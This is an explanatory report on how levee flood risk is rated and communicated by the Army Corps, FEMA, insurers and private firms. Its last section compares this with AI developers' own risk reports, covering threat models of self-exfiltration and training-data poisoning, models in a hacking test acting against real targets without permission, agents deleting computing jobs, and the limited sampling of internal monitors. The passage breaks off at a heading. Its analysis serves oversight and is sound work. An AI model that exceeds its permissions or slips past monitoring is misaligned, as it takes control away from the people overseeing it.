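The chapter reports that 84 percent of levees are low or very low risk, 13 percent moderate and 3 percent high or very high. One passage applies these figures to all assessed levees in the country and another only to levees outside the Corps' program, so they can't safely be used to update the 2018 figures. The chapter also reports that 45 Corps levees rated high or very high risk have full or provisional accreditation from FEMA, which lets the flood map show the land behind them as protected.

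Anyone can now look up a levee's summary in the National Levee Database, a large improvement on 2007, when journalists had to request a list. But residents can't tell whether a "low" rating came from a quick screening or a full calculation unless the summary includes that information.

### Who explained the Katrina failures

A levee's rating is a forecast that a flood may not test for decades, but once a levee has failed, several teams can examine the same soil and broken wall. Teams from three large engineering inquiries did this after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and only one of the teams worked for the builder, the Army Corps of Engineers.

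The Corps set up and paid for the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET). Its director, Ed Link of the University of Maryland, had earlier run research for the Corps. Its members came from the Corps, other agencies, universities and companies. In its 2006 report, IPET attributed most of the 50 major breaches to water that ran over the levees and eroded them. Four happened because the foundations gave way before water reached the top. They included the breaches on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals, which carry rainwater from the city to Lake Pontchartrain.

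According to IPET, the canal failures began when rising water pushed the concrete floodwalls outward, opening a gap between the wall and the soil on the canal side. Water filled the gap, and the extra pressure pushed the wall and the soil behind it away from the canal. The designers had not allowed for this. IPET concluded that the city's defenses had been a system in name only, but it found no evidence of negligence or malfeasance by the government or its contractors.

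Raymond Seed and Robert Bea of the University of California, Berkeley, led a second team, funded mostly by the National Science Foundation. The team agreed with IPET that the canal walls had failed at water levels they should have withstood. It disagreed about some details, such as which layer of soil had slipped at the 17th Street Canal, and more sharply about what the designers should have known. The Corps had tested a similar wall at full scale in the 1980s and a gap had opened, so the Berkeley team considered the failure foreseeable. It also criticised the safety margins as too small for a city, and it divided responsibility among the Corps, Congress and local bodies.

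Louisiana's transportation department commissioned the third inquiry, Team Louisiana, led by Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University. The team held the Corps mainly responsible. It concluded that the agency had designed for a weaker storm than the weather records justified and had used outdated land elevations, which left some walls lower than intended.

The three teams largely agreed on the physical cause of the canal failures, and the Corps's own team admitted that the designs had failed. They disagreed mostly about whether the Corps should have foreseen the failures and who was to blame. The Corps-funded team found no negligence, while the state-funded team blamed the Corps. Three inquiries are too few to prove that funding shaped the conclusions, but they suggest that a builder-led team is more reliable on how a protection failed than on whether the builder should have known.

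Independence didn't prevent mistakes either. The Berkeley report blamed local bodies for the choice of floodwalls, on the understanding that local opposition had stopped the Corps from building the gates it wanted at the mouths of the canals to keep storm water out. In 2015, after going through the project records, J. David Rogers, G. Paul Kemp, H. J. Bosworth and Raymond Seed revised that account in *Water Policy*.

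Researchers found that the Corps itself had recommended higher floodwalls for the 17th Street Canal. It preferred gates only for the Orleans Avenue and London Avenue canals, where they were cheaper. The Orleans Levee Board, the local sponsor, then persuaded Congress to require floodwalls on all three. The Corps also misread a wall test it ran in the 1980s and concluded that the steel sheets under the walls needed to reach only 17 feet deep instead of 31 to 46 feet. The shorter sheets saved about $100 million but made the walls much less reliable.

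Seed had led the Berkeley team and Rogers had belonged to it, so they were correcting their own work, nine years after the original report. Kemp had been on Team Louisiana, and Bosworth worked with Levees.org, a group that campaigns to hold the Corps responsible for the flood, so this account also came from people with a stake in the question. Its advantage is that it relies on documents others can read.

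### Homes inside Houston's reservoirs

The Corps misjudged the strength of its own walls in New Orleans. It understood the danger in Houston well, but most of the people exposed to that danger did not.

Addicks and Barker are two earthen dams that the Corps finished in the 1940s on what was then prairie west of Houston. Their reservoirs are normally dry. After heavy rain the Corps closes the gates and holds the water back to protect neighborhoods downstream. It bought only part of the land that a full reservoir would cover, and developers later built on much of the rest. By 2017 about 14,000 homes stood inside the two flood pools, according to an investigation that year by ProPublica and the Texas Tribune.

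In August 2017, rain from Hurricane Harvey raised both pools past the edge of the government's land and flooded thousands of those homes. The dams held, and people upstream were flooded because the protection worked as intended. No LSAC rating for a levee would account for this kind of flooding.

The Corps had known for decades that a large enough storm would do this. It had discussed the problem with local officials and in public meetings, but had no routine way of telling each new buyer. In the 1990s, Fort Bend County, which contains part of the Barker reservoir, had developers add a note to their plats, the survey maps they file when they divide land into lots. The note stated that the subdivision was next to the reservoir and subject to "extended controlled inundation" under the Corps' management.

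Most of the residents did not know about the risk, though it was on the public record. Few home buyers ever look at a plat, and those who did might not have understood from its wording that the government could store floodwater in their homes.

The Flood Control Act of 1928 largely protects the federal government from damages claims over floodwater, so the owners of the land flooded upstream argued instead that the government had taken their property without paying for it. In December 2019 Judge Charles Lettow of the Court of Federal Claims agreed for 13 test properties, finding that the flooding was a foreseeable result of how the Corps had designed and operated the dams. In October 2022 he awarded six test owners a total of about $454,000.

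Downstream owners, whose homes flooded when the Corps opened the gates during the storm, brought a separate case. Another judge dismissed it in February 2020, ruling that they had no property right to perfect flood control. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal in June 2022 and sent the case back.

None of these rulings made the Corps liable for failing to warn people. The owners' claim was based on the flooding itself, so such a claim gives a builder a reason to buy the land or avoid the flood, but little reason to tell buyers about the risk.

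### Outside review of the Corps' work

Two years after Katrina, in the Water Resources Development Act of 2007, Congress required outside experts to review many of the Corps' project studies, the documents in which the agency compares possible projects and recommends one. The requirement originally covered studies of projects that would cost more than $45 million, that a state's governor asked to have reviewed, or that the Corps' chief considered controversial. Congress raised the cost threshold to $200 million in 2014.

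The reviewers are independent in some of the ways set out in the first section. The Corps pays for the review and hires an outside organization to run it, but that organization chooses the experts. The panel's report and the Corps' written response both become public. The Corps doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, but it has to explain why if it doesn't.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in 2012. It found that the reviews had improved the technical quality of the studies and led the Corps to explain its decisions more fully, but had seldom changed which project the Corps chose. Some Corps officials told GAO that the reviews came too late to change the choice, after the agency had settled on its preferred option.

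GAO also found that the Corps sent some studies to outside review unnecessarily, which added cost and delay. The Corps checked the contractors that ran the reviews for general conflicts of interest, but it lacked a thorough process for checking their independence on each project. Those project checks matter because a contractor can be independent of the Corps overall and still have a stake in one of its decisions.

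The 2007 requirement would not have settled the Senate managers' concern about levee ratings, because it applies to studies of proposed projects and an LSAC rating describes an existing levee. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Levee Safety Program Implementation* (2007) assigned regional offices to review and approve risk assessment reports. The people who approve an assessment are therefore somewhat separate from the engineers who write it, but all of them work for the Corps.

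Congress created an outside body with a view of the whole program, the National Committee on Levee Safety, to make recommendations on levee safety. It has federal, state, local and private members. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Levee Safety* lists the committee as dormant in 2026.

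## Local sponsors, hired engineers and FEMA's flood map

FEMA's flood map, unlike a Corps rating, can create obligations for people behind a levee. The map outlines the Special Flood Hazard Area, the land that a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year would cover. Owners there must buy flood insurance if they have a mortgage from a federally regulated lender, and new buildings must meet stricter rules. If FEMA accredits a levee, it maps the land behind the levee as outside this area, and the duty to insure ends. The local sponsor starts the accreditation process and pays for it.

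### From the engineer's seal to the map

The sponsor hires a professional engineer to show that the levee meets the federal criteria. The regulation, published online in the eCFR as *Identification and Mapping of Special Hazard Areas*, requires a river levee to stand at least three feet above the 1 percent flood, and four feet near bridges and other places that narrow the river. FEMA occasionally accepts less, but never under two feet. The levee in the first section's invented city would not meet these criteria because its top is exactly level with that flood.

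The engineer also has to analyze erosion, seepage, settling, the stability of the foundation and the rainwater that collects on the land side. The sponsor supplies its plans for operation and maintenance, which must include testing gates and pumps at least once a year.

These criteria require "reasonable assurance" of protection against the 1 percent flood, but not an estimate of the chance that the levee will fail. A levee that barely passes therefore gets the same result as one that would hold back a far rarer flood.

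Under the regulation, the engineer's signature is not a warranty, so it means less than many residents might think. An engineer who certifies data states that they are accurate to the best of the engineer's knowledge. An engineer who certifies an analysis states that it is correct and follows sound engineering practice.

FEMA then reviews the documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Locally Operated Levees* (2011) reports that FEMA does not physically inspect the levee in detail. According to The American Surveyor's *Vantage Point* (2011), FEMA's instructions call the review a "completeness check". The review begins with the engineer's certification and the levee's height above the flood.

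| Step | Who is responsible | What it means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | An engineer, or a federal agency that designs levees | The levee meets the criteria, in the signer's professional judgement | The chance of failure |
| Accreditation | FEMA | The documents meet the federal criteria | How the levee will perform in a flood |
| Flood map | FEMA | The land is outside the 1 percent hazard area | How likely and how deep a flood would be if the levee failed |
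| End of the insurance duty | Federal law | A lender no longer has to require flood insurance | Whether the owner would be wise to keep it |

Someone who sees only the map may conclude that FEMA has found the levee safe, although nobody in the process has said so. The National Research Council found that older maps didn't identify land behind accredited levees. Newer maps shade it as a zone of moderate to low hazard, which the council thought encouraged people to believe that levees had removed the danger.

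A sponsor that can't produce the documents loses accreditation. FEMA therefore treats missing evidence much as the buyers in Grossman's example treat a blank box, but it acts slowly. It can accredit a levee provisionally for 24 months while the sponsor gathers the documents. If they don't arrive, redrawing the map takes roughly another 18 months, so the map can show undocumented protection for about three and a half years.

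The Congressional Research Service counted the results from June 2006 to January 2011. Of the levees that completed the provisional process, 1,150 kept their accreditation and 687 (37 percent) lost it. The count doesn't separate levees that fell short of the criteria from those whose sponsors never sent the documents.

Some levees have no sponsor to begin the process. The Infrastructure Report Card (2025) reports that more than one-third of US levees have no known owner.

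### Who hires and who signs

The engineer's client is usually the party that most wants the levee accredited. As of 2011, nobody had independently assessed how well the accreditation process worked, and there were no data on how much owners spent on it.

Until 2005, FEMA accepted the Corps' routine maintenance inspections as sufficient evidence for levees in the Corps' repair program. When FEMA began asking for more data on the levees and the water they would face, some owners learned that their levees offered less protection than they had thought.

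Sponsors generally can't hire the Corps instead, because a law from 2000 bars it from selling them this work if private firms can do it. The Corps can still certify the levees it operates. The regulation lets a federal agency that designs levees certify a levee without submitting the structural analyses required of everyone else, so the Corps may certify its own design with less documentation than a private engineer would need.

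Fear of lawsuits gives a hired engineer a reason to be strict. The Congressional Research Service heard that this fear had led some firms to decline levee work, and that some owners had found another solution, such as having the city's own engineer sign. A city engineer depends on the sponsor for a salary, not just a fee. Some proposals would give certifying firms immunity, which might make certification cheaper but would remove one of the few reasons to refuse a paying client.

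Some sponsors can now also choose their method. GEI Consultants' *What FEMA's new levee accreditation pathway means to local sponsors* (2026) explains that FEMA will accept a risk assessment that follows the Corps' method in place of some of the older structural checks. GEI, which sells this work, attributes the change to a recent update to the regulation. But the official text shows no amendment to the levee criteria since 1986, so the change is probably in FEMA's guidance.

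A risk assessment is better suited to the question because it deals with uncertainty and with how the whole levee would behave. But a sponsor could try both methods and submit the more favorable result, which would tend to understate the risk for the same reason that choosing the safest-looking of five designs does. FEMA could guard against this by requiring sponsors to submit every assessment they commission.

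### What sponsors gain and lose

Losing accreditation brings insurance bills and building restrictions, which can reduce land values and tax revenue. Federal repair aid gives sponsors another reason to want a good result. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Why Inspection?* told sponsors that they had to keep a levee at least "minimally acceptable" to remain eligible for that aid. The Corps also shares inspection results with FEMA, so a bad inspection can threaten both repair aid and accreditation. A sponsor seeking money for a stronger levee has the opposite incentive, because it has to show that the present one is inadequate.

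In *Paterno v. State of California*, a court held the state liable for a levee that it operated but hadn't built. A sponsor that fears a similar ruling has a reason to look for faults and fix them. But if it can't afford the repairs, it also has a reason not to look, because a study would later prove that it knew about the faults.

When the Corps proposes a levee, it counts preventing damage to buildings as a benefit, but when it rates the finished levee, it counts the same buildings as "consequences" of a failure. The 34 levee owners and operators who wrote to the Army in 2022 said this improperly recasts benefits as risks, and accused the Corps of using it to make sponsors responsible for land they don't control.

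The two ways of counting are consistent, because a levee can prevent most of the damage to a house and still leave some risk. But the owners were right that they don't fully control that risk. If new building in the invented city raised every possible loss by 10 percent, the average yearly loss would rise from $6.3 million to $6.9 million, however well the sponsor maintained the levee. Sponsors know their levees well, but most have no power over zoning, which cities and counties control.

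A rating that combines the chance of failure with its consequences is useful to residents but a poor measure of the sponsor's work. The Corps could meet the objection by giving the chance and the consequences equal prominence. Leaving out the consequences would be worse, since residents need to know how many people a breach could reach. Some supporters of the letter, including a Texas county's economic development council, also had an interest in growth behind levees.

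The owners made a stronger case about procedure. Most ratings came from quick screenings, only the Corps' own assessments counted, and sponsors had no good way to challenge the results. The owners asked the Corps to grade the quality of its levee data, and those grades would help residents too.

### Natomas: a certification that didn't last

Natomas is a deep basin beside the Sacramento River, partly inside the city of Sacramento. After major floods in 1986, the Corps found that the basin's levees couldn't hold the 1 percent flood. The Sacramento County Grand Jury's *North Natomas* (2007), an investigation by a citizens' panel, describes the city's response.

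The city had just opened the area to development and planned for it to produce surplus tax revenue for the rest of Sacramento. When FEMA prepared to redraw the map, the city asked it to wait five to ten years. FEMA refused, but in 1988 Congress delayed the new building rules until November 1992. In 1990, however, the city adopted a policy that in effect stopped new housing until the levees regained their certification.

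In 1998 the Corps certified that improved levees met the 1 percent standard. The city lifted its restrictions, and more than 30,000 people moved in.

The local agency, the Sacramento Area Flood Control Agency, did much to uncover the mistake. After high water exposed some weaknesses, it asked for a new evaluation and commissioned its own study. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Corps Finds Some Sacramento Levees Not Up to Standard* (2006) reports that this study was the first to identify the faults. In July 2006 the Corps wrote that it could "no longer support our original position". Of the 26 miles of levee around Natomas, 20 needed work.

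FEMA didn't change the map at once. It said it would not re-evaluate the area if local officials fixed the levees, and the city kept issuing building permits. In November 2006 the state's water department advised the city to consider limiting construction. The grand jury recommended stopping construction until the levees met the standard. It also quoted 1992 congressional testimony that described the 1 percent flood as an insurance standard, not a safety standard.

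In January 2008 the Corps announced that the levees couldn't withstand even a flood with about a 1 in 30 chance of occurring in any year. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that about 60,000 residents were at risk and that a flood could leave the basin under 15 feet of water. FEMA proposed a high-risk zone in which builders might have to raise new buildings up to 20 feet.

*Levee report shocks city* (jeanetteali, 2008), a blog repost of a Sacramento Bee article, quotes Mayor Heather Fargo as "very frustrated and very angry" with the Corps and FEMA. The decision threatened 8,200 approved homes that didn't yet have building permits. Owners who waited until the new map took effect to buy a typical flood policy would also pay $1,390 a year instead of $769.

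City leaders questioned the Corps' evaluation, which had closely examined only two sections of levee. Examining so few sections would be a serious flaw in an estimate of total risk, but it matters much less for certification, because one weak place is enough to flood the basin, and the Corps found seepage and unstable slopes in both sections.

No flood has shown who was right, but the engineering evidence favors the people who gave the warnings. The ten years without a disaster after the 1998 certification prove little. The chance of such a decade was about 90 percent if the levees could hold every flood up to the 1 percent flood, and still about 71 percent if a 1 in 30 flood was enough to make them fail.

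The dispute also shows that local bodies can have different interests. The flood agency investigated its own levees and publicized the result, perhaps partly because it was seeking money for a $370 million upgrade, while the city controlled land use and wanted growth. This supports the levee owners' point in 2022 that the body that runs a levee often can't control building behind it. Even an independent statement of residual risk won't protect residents if the body that controls building ignores it.

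FEMA put Natomas in the high-risk zone in December 2008, which in effect stopped construction. The City of Sacramento's *Natomas Floodplain* explains that since June 2015 the area has had an interim designation that still counts as high risk but allows building. Owners with federally backed mortgages must keep their flood insurance because the levee work isn't complete.

### Metro East and Dallas

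Local leaders in Metro East, the Illinois suburbs across the Mississippi from St. Louis, had a better argument from experience, because their levees had held during the record flood of 1993. In 2007, after the Corps advised that it could not vouch for the levees' protection against the 1 percent flood, FEMA announced that it would withdraw their accreditation. The Corps was worried about underseepage, in which river water passes through sandy soil beneath a levee and can carry the soil away.

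Local governments and business interests warned that the change would damage the region's economy, and in 2010 they sued FEMA, disputing its evidence. Meanwhile, three counties raised a sales tax for repairs and set up a joint council, which hired its own engineers. The engineers designed wells to relieve the water pressure, wide banks of earth to hold down the soil and underground walls to block seepage.

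The sponsors' own plans confirmed that the levees needed substantial work. The 1993 flood was useful evidence but not conclusive, because seepage can weaken the ground without causing an immediate breach. The council was right that it could meet FEMA's standard for much less than it would cost to restore the protection the Corps had designed the levees to provide, but the cheaper project also gave residents less protection.

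The National Research Council described this conflict in general terms. A community may be able to afford only the repairs that FEMA's standard requires, while the Corps refuses to permit any repair that falls short of the levee's original design. The levee then stays as it is, even though both agencies may be following their own rules.

In Dallas, the first warning was too severe. In 2009 the Corps rated the city's levees "unacceptable" and told the city and FEMA that the levees wouldn't perform as designed. The city spent more than $25 million on engineering studies and began to correct 198 maintenance faults. Using those studies, the Corps reassessed the levees and found that high water would last hours or days, not months, so the levees were less likely to become saturated and fail. It also concluded that past slides on the levee slopes did not pose an unacceptable risk.

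Dallas could afford better evidence, but a small levee district often can't. If only wealthy sponsors can challenge an assessment, errors that overstate the risk will persist mostly in poor places.

### How appeals and amendments change the map

FEMA lets communities and owners dispute a map before it takes effect and ask for changes afterwards, though the grounds differ. In Natomas, officials could appeal the predicted flood height but not the hazard zone.

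Under the eCFR rules, a community can seek a change to the flood map by submitting better data, correcting an error or showing that conditions have changed. An owner can have land removed from the hazard area by raising it with earth to at least the level of the 1 percent flood. A community has to report new data within six months, whether the data show a higher or lower flood level, but FEMA often depends on the community to tell it about them.

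Devin Lea and Sarah Pralle studied five years of map changes in 255 counties and reported in 2021 that appeals and amendments removed buildings from the high-risk area far more often than they added them. Those changes may have been correct. New York City appealed its draft maps in 2015, arguing that they wrongly put about 26,000 buildings in the high-risk area, and FEMA agreed the next year to redraw the maps.

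Owners' requests for corrections can bias a flood map toward understating risk even if FEMA decides every case correctly. Suppose a new map wrongly includes 100 buildings in the high-risk area and wrongly leaves out another 100. Owners of the wrongly included buildings have a reason to pay for a survey and apply for a correction. Hardly anyone would pay to have a building added. If all 100 owners succeed, the map has half as many errors, but all the remaining errors understate the risk.

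Removing a building from FEMA's high-risk flood area can also look like a finding that the site is safe. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that FEMA had granted requests to remove 30 buildings at Camp Mystic, a Texas summer camp, and its sister site from the area. In July that year, a flood at the camp killed 27 campers and counselors. FEMA's decisions may have followed the rules, since a larger flood can still reach a building that sits above the level of the 1 percent flood.

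FEMA could partly correct the imbalance by checking a random sample of buildings just outside the high-risk area. It could also publish how many buildings each round of changes adds and removes.

### What a flood insurance premium reveals

FEMA sells flood insurance as well as drawing the map, but it is under less pressure than a private insurer to price the risks the map leaves out. A private insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. FEMA's program has had to borrow billions from the Treasury to pay claims, as GAO notes, and the law requires it to charge some customers less than their full risk warrants.

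In October 2021, FEMA began pricing flood insurance building by building under a method called Risk Rating 2.0. The premium for a house behind an accredited levee can therefore reflect some levee risk, even though the map shows the house outside the hazard area.

The FEMA *Levees & Your Community Fact Sheet* (2025) tells communities that a levee's age, quality and chance of overtopping or breaching all affect premiums. But in GAO's *National Levee Database* (2025), published two months later, FEMA officials said that new data on a levee's condition may not change premiums substantially. According to GAO's *After Hurricane Katrina, Monitoring Levees Gets a National Approach* (2025), the levee rating is one of 22 factors.

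The statements are compatible, because a factor can be part of a formula and still have little effect on the result. But a homeowner can't tell the levee's condition from the premium, and a premium that stays the same after a bad inspection isn't evidence that the levee is sound.

Yearly increases are capped at 18 percent for most primary homes, which makes the price even harder to interpret. Insurance Journal (2023) reports GAO's finding that the median premium in December 2022 was $689 and would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. A policy that started at $689 would need four maximum yearly increases to get there, assuming the risk stayed the same. About one-third of policyholders were already paying the full price, so neighbors with similar houses could pay very different amounts.

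Even the full price depends on assumptions about the levee. For levees that the Corps had not screened, FEMA assumed an average chance of breach at each water level, so it treated neglected and well-kept levees alike. Where it had no usable estimate of overtopping, it assumed a yearly chance of 1 percent for accredited levees and 2 percent for others.

For accredited levees, FEMA also capped its national flood model's estimate of the yearly chance of overtopping at 1 percent and left lower estimates unchanged. If the model's estimates for two accredited levees were 2 percent and 0.5 percent, the cap would reduce the first to 1 percent and their average from 1.25 percent to 0.75 percent.

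When FEMA compared the rough national model with better data, the model generally overstated the protection levees provide. It makes some sense to trust a detailed local certification over such a model, but a poor result from a model that tends to err in the levee's favor should be examined rather than automatically replaced. The rule also means that an engineer's signature can lower the price of insurance as well as change the map.

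The Congressional Research Service reported in 2023 that several Louisiana parishes were suing FEMA over the new prices because they believed its method gave too little credit for levees and other flood defenses. Some levees may well deserve more credit than an average assumption gives them, but their sponsors would need to provide the data to show it.

Residents would learn more from a map of residual risk than from a premium. The Corps has mapped how deep the water from a 0.2 percent flood would be in New Orleans before and after the post-Katrina levee improvements. In 2012 Congress included areas of residual risk behind levees in the mapping program it set out for FEMA, but the bills to require that insurance maps show residual risk, mentioned in the first section, had not passed by 2023.

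### Letters and private flood scores

Under a 2007 law, California sends yearly flood risk notices to owners of property behind levees in the joint state and federal flood system in the Central Valley. The owners don't have to look up a map, and the notice comes from the state rather than from a seller.

In early reader surveys reported by the National Research Council, 77 percent of respondents in 2010 and 85 percent in 2011 said the mailing had raised their awareness of flood risk "a lot" or "somewhat". Only 12 percent and 14 percent, respectively, said it had encouraged them to buy insurance. Respondents were probably more interested in the mailing than recipients who didn't answer the survey, so the effect on all recipients may have been smaller.

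A campaign by Sacramento's flood agency had a narrower aim and more success. When improved levees took part of the city out of the high-risk area, about 46,000 owners were about to be freed from the requirement to carry flood insurance. The agency and FEMA's insurance program spent six months urging them to keep their policies, and 70 percent did. The policies also became cheaper, so the campaign doesn't explain the whole result. In a survey beforehand, homeowners said they would stay insured if the price fell by about half and local flood officials explained the risk.

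Private companies now publish their own estimates of flood risk. First Street, a climate-risk firm, gives each property a score called a Flood Factor. Its model covers flooding from rain, rivers, tides and storm surge, according to ASFPM, the national association of state floodplain managers. Paying users can see estimated water depths for floods of different sizes. Because First Street doesn't build levees or collect property taxes, it has less reason than a city to prefer a low estimate. But it sells risk data, so it benefits from public concern about flooding.

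A national model can be wrong about individual houses. In 2024, Jochen Schubert, Katharine Mach and Brett Sanders compared First Street's data with a more detailed model of Los Angeles and found that the two often disagreed about which properties were at risk. An error can cost a seller money, and although owners have a legal right to appeal FEMA's map, they have no such right with a company's score.

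Real estate interests have used this weakness to get the scores removed from property listings. Zillow, a large property website, added First Street's climate-risk scores in 2024 and removed them in late 2025 after complaints from real estate agents and the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a listings supplier that questioned the scores' accuracy. Zillow kept a link to First Street's website, where buyers can still find the scores if they know to look, much as buyers near Houston's reservoirs would have had to know to read a plat.

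Showing the range of uncertainty and offering a way to correct mistakes would have answered the complaint about accuracy without hiding the estimate. Any correction process should also include a search for scores that are too low, or it will have the same bias as appeals against FEMA's map.

### Several speakers, one understandable message

A family behind a levee may now see a "high" risk rating from the Corps, a FEMA map that puts the house outside the high-risk area, a premium that covers part of the risk and a private score based on a different model. All four could be correct by their own definitions. Such conflicts already occur, since 45 Corps levees have both a high or very high risk rating and FEMA accreditation.

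The National Research Council concluded in 2013 that inconsistent messages from several agencies were confusing people. It called for one federal message with consistent terms, transparent data and open discussion of how officials determine the risk, and wanted FEMA to take the lead. It also wanted the Corps and FEMA to assess levees by a common method.

Local officials would still have to deliver much of that message. In the FEMA surveys that the council cited, 47 percent of respondents expected to hear about flood risk from their mayor. When asked how often they heard about it from local officials, respondents most commonly answered "never", as 45 percent did in 2011. As Natomas showed, a mayor may also have the most to lose from the news.

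A common message only needs each agency to give the yearly chance of overtopping, the yearly chance of a breach and the likely depth of water, using the same definitions. Residents could then see whether the agencies disagree about the levee or are answering different questions. The agencies shouldn't have to publish the same estimate, since that could hide a real disagreement and make an error harder to find.

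## AI developers' reports on their own systems

People who want to know how risky an AI model is have fewer sources to compare than people who live behind a levee. The fullest public account usually comes from the company that built the model, ran most of the tests and decides when to release it.

### How Anthropic makes a risk report

Anthropic began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report examines whether the company's models might act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rates the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". It describes the risk as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues saw it and doesn't try to prove that the risk was below a set limit.

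The work starts with a threat model, a description of how a system could cause serious harm. The authors then gather evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, describe the mitigations that would prevent or limit the harm, and rate the risk in words. METR and an internal team that had not written the pilot report reviewed it. Both accepted the rating but doubted some of the evidence and arguments. The authors revised the text over several rounds and published it while still disagreeing with some of the criticism.

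Anthropic (2025) removed passages from the public version if they would directly help someone misuse a model, or if they would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. A company is a poor judge of which of its own secrets the public needs. Anthropic partly dealt with this by showing both reviewers the removed text and asking whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for these reports, including their timing, contents, redactions and outside review. Anthropic writes the policy and can change it. The current version took effect on July 8, 2026, a week before the evidence cutoff for the August report.

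### From claims to a rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) presents its argument as numbered claims about what earlier models and training incentives give reason to expect and what the company's tests found. The company's *Sabotage Risk Report* on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, has the same structure and includes a claim that the model couldn't undermine those tests.

The August 2026 report made the reasoning more formal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through its section on misalignment claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in most situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. The risk is the sum over all three:

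R = p₁H₁u₁ + p₂H₂u₂ + p₃H₃u₃

Here p is the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, H is the harm expected if it does, and u is the share of that harm the mitigations fail to stop. The levee formula in the first section has the same form, with the loss L split into H and u. But Anthropic mostly uses words such as "low" and "very unlikely" to argue for the size of these terms.

Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they can't do much harm without leaving traces in their reasoning or actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

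An invented example shows how much doubt about the claim matters. Suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 1 percent chance of an unknown misalignment, and the mitigations let through 10 percent of the harm. The expected loss is then 0.1 percent of the full harm. If the claim is false, the chance might be 5 percent and the mitigations might let through 80 percent, for an expected loss of 4 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the claim should expect a loss of 0.49 percent, almost five times the loss if the claim is true. More than four-fifths of that 0.49 percent comes from the 10 percent chance that the claim is false.

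Anthropic thought its claims supported a risk rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Thezvi agreed with the "low" rating but not with all of the argument. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of its successors. Arguing that each is unlikely doesn't show that unlisted pathways are unlikely. Anthropic's analysis also covers only deliberate harm, although much of the damage in OpenAI's July 2026 security failures seemed to be a side effect of agents pursuing their tasks.

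### Which ratings rose in August 2026

A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), compares the new ratings with the previous ones.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low | Low |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low |
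| Automated research and development | Disputed | Low |

Sources conflict on the last row. The blogger wrote that the rating stayed at "low", but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the February rating as "very low" and finds it inadequately supported. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic changed the February report between the two accounts, since METR (2026) expected it to revise the public version.

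Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of evidence from outside the company. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, models acted against real targets without permission, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the higher rating before it had seen the transcripts, but its own testing had not produced the evidence behind the change.

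Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company also said that its research was significantly faster with AI, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. The speed matters because faster research could bring more dangerous models sooner.

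That claim puts an upper limit on the speedup but doesn't estimate it, so research could be going 1.2 or 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic was also less confident about the claim than before, partly because its models had come close to the top scores on its best tests, so those tests could no longer measure further progress. Outsiders can't check the claim without the company's internal records, and they would have learned more from a range and the method behind it.

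### The safeguard that was off for eleven months

The rating for known types of weapons rose because Anthropic found a mistake. The company normally uses classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers were off for all traffic from the contractors who rate and comment on its models' answers. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that hired them, had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged.

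Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it still had. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no sign of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that meaningful help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained use. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each, so sustained use was common. The search is better evidence than the argument about time, although it couldn't cover transcripts that Anthropic hadn't kept.

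The classifiers were still off when Anthropic published its February ratings. Nothing suggests that the company knew, so its optimism was sincere, and a law against lying would not have prevented it. A reviewer who read only the report would also have missed the problem, because finding it required testing whether the classifiers were running.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a lapse that Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily about four months after it ended.

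### What only the developer can see

Developers know about models that nobody outside their companies has used. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in the August document, Anthropic disclosed a model that was more capable than Mythos 5 and that it planned to use only internally. The model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent.

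Developers also know how much of their systems' activity they monitor. Anthropic's monitors check all internal traffic of some kinds, but only 0.2 percent of one broad category in which models use software tools. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents that raised the misalignment rating all fell in that category. If the sampling is random, an incident that leaves 100 separate records has about an 18 percent chance of having at least one checked.

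Some agents had no monitoring. One employee's agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic learned of this from the missing jobs. The company believes the deletion was an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

Anthropic published these facts but withheld others, including simple ways to disable its monitoring. It lists ten controls that protect its models from theft, but redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic has good security reasons for the redactions, but readers can't judge any single control without the full text, as an outside reviewer with access to it could. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could request such a review of the August report but had not done so.

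### What other developers publish

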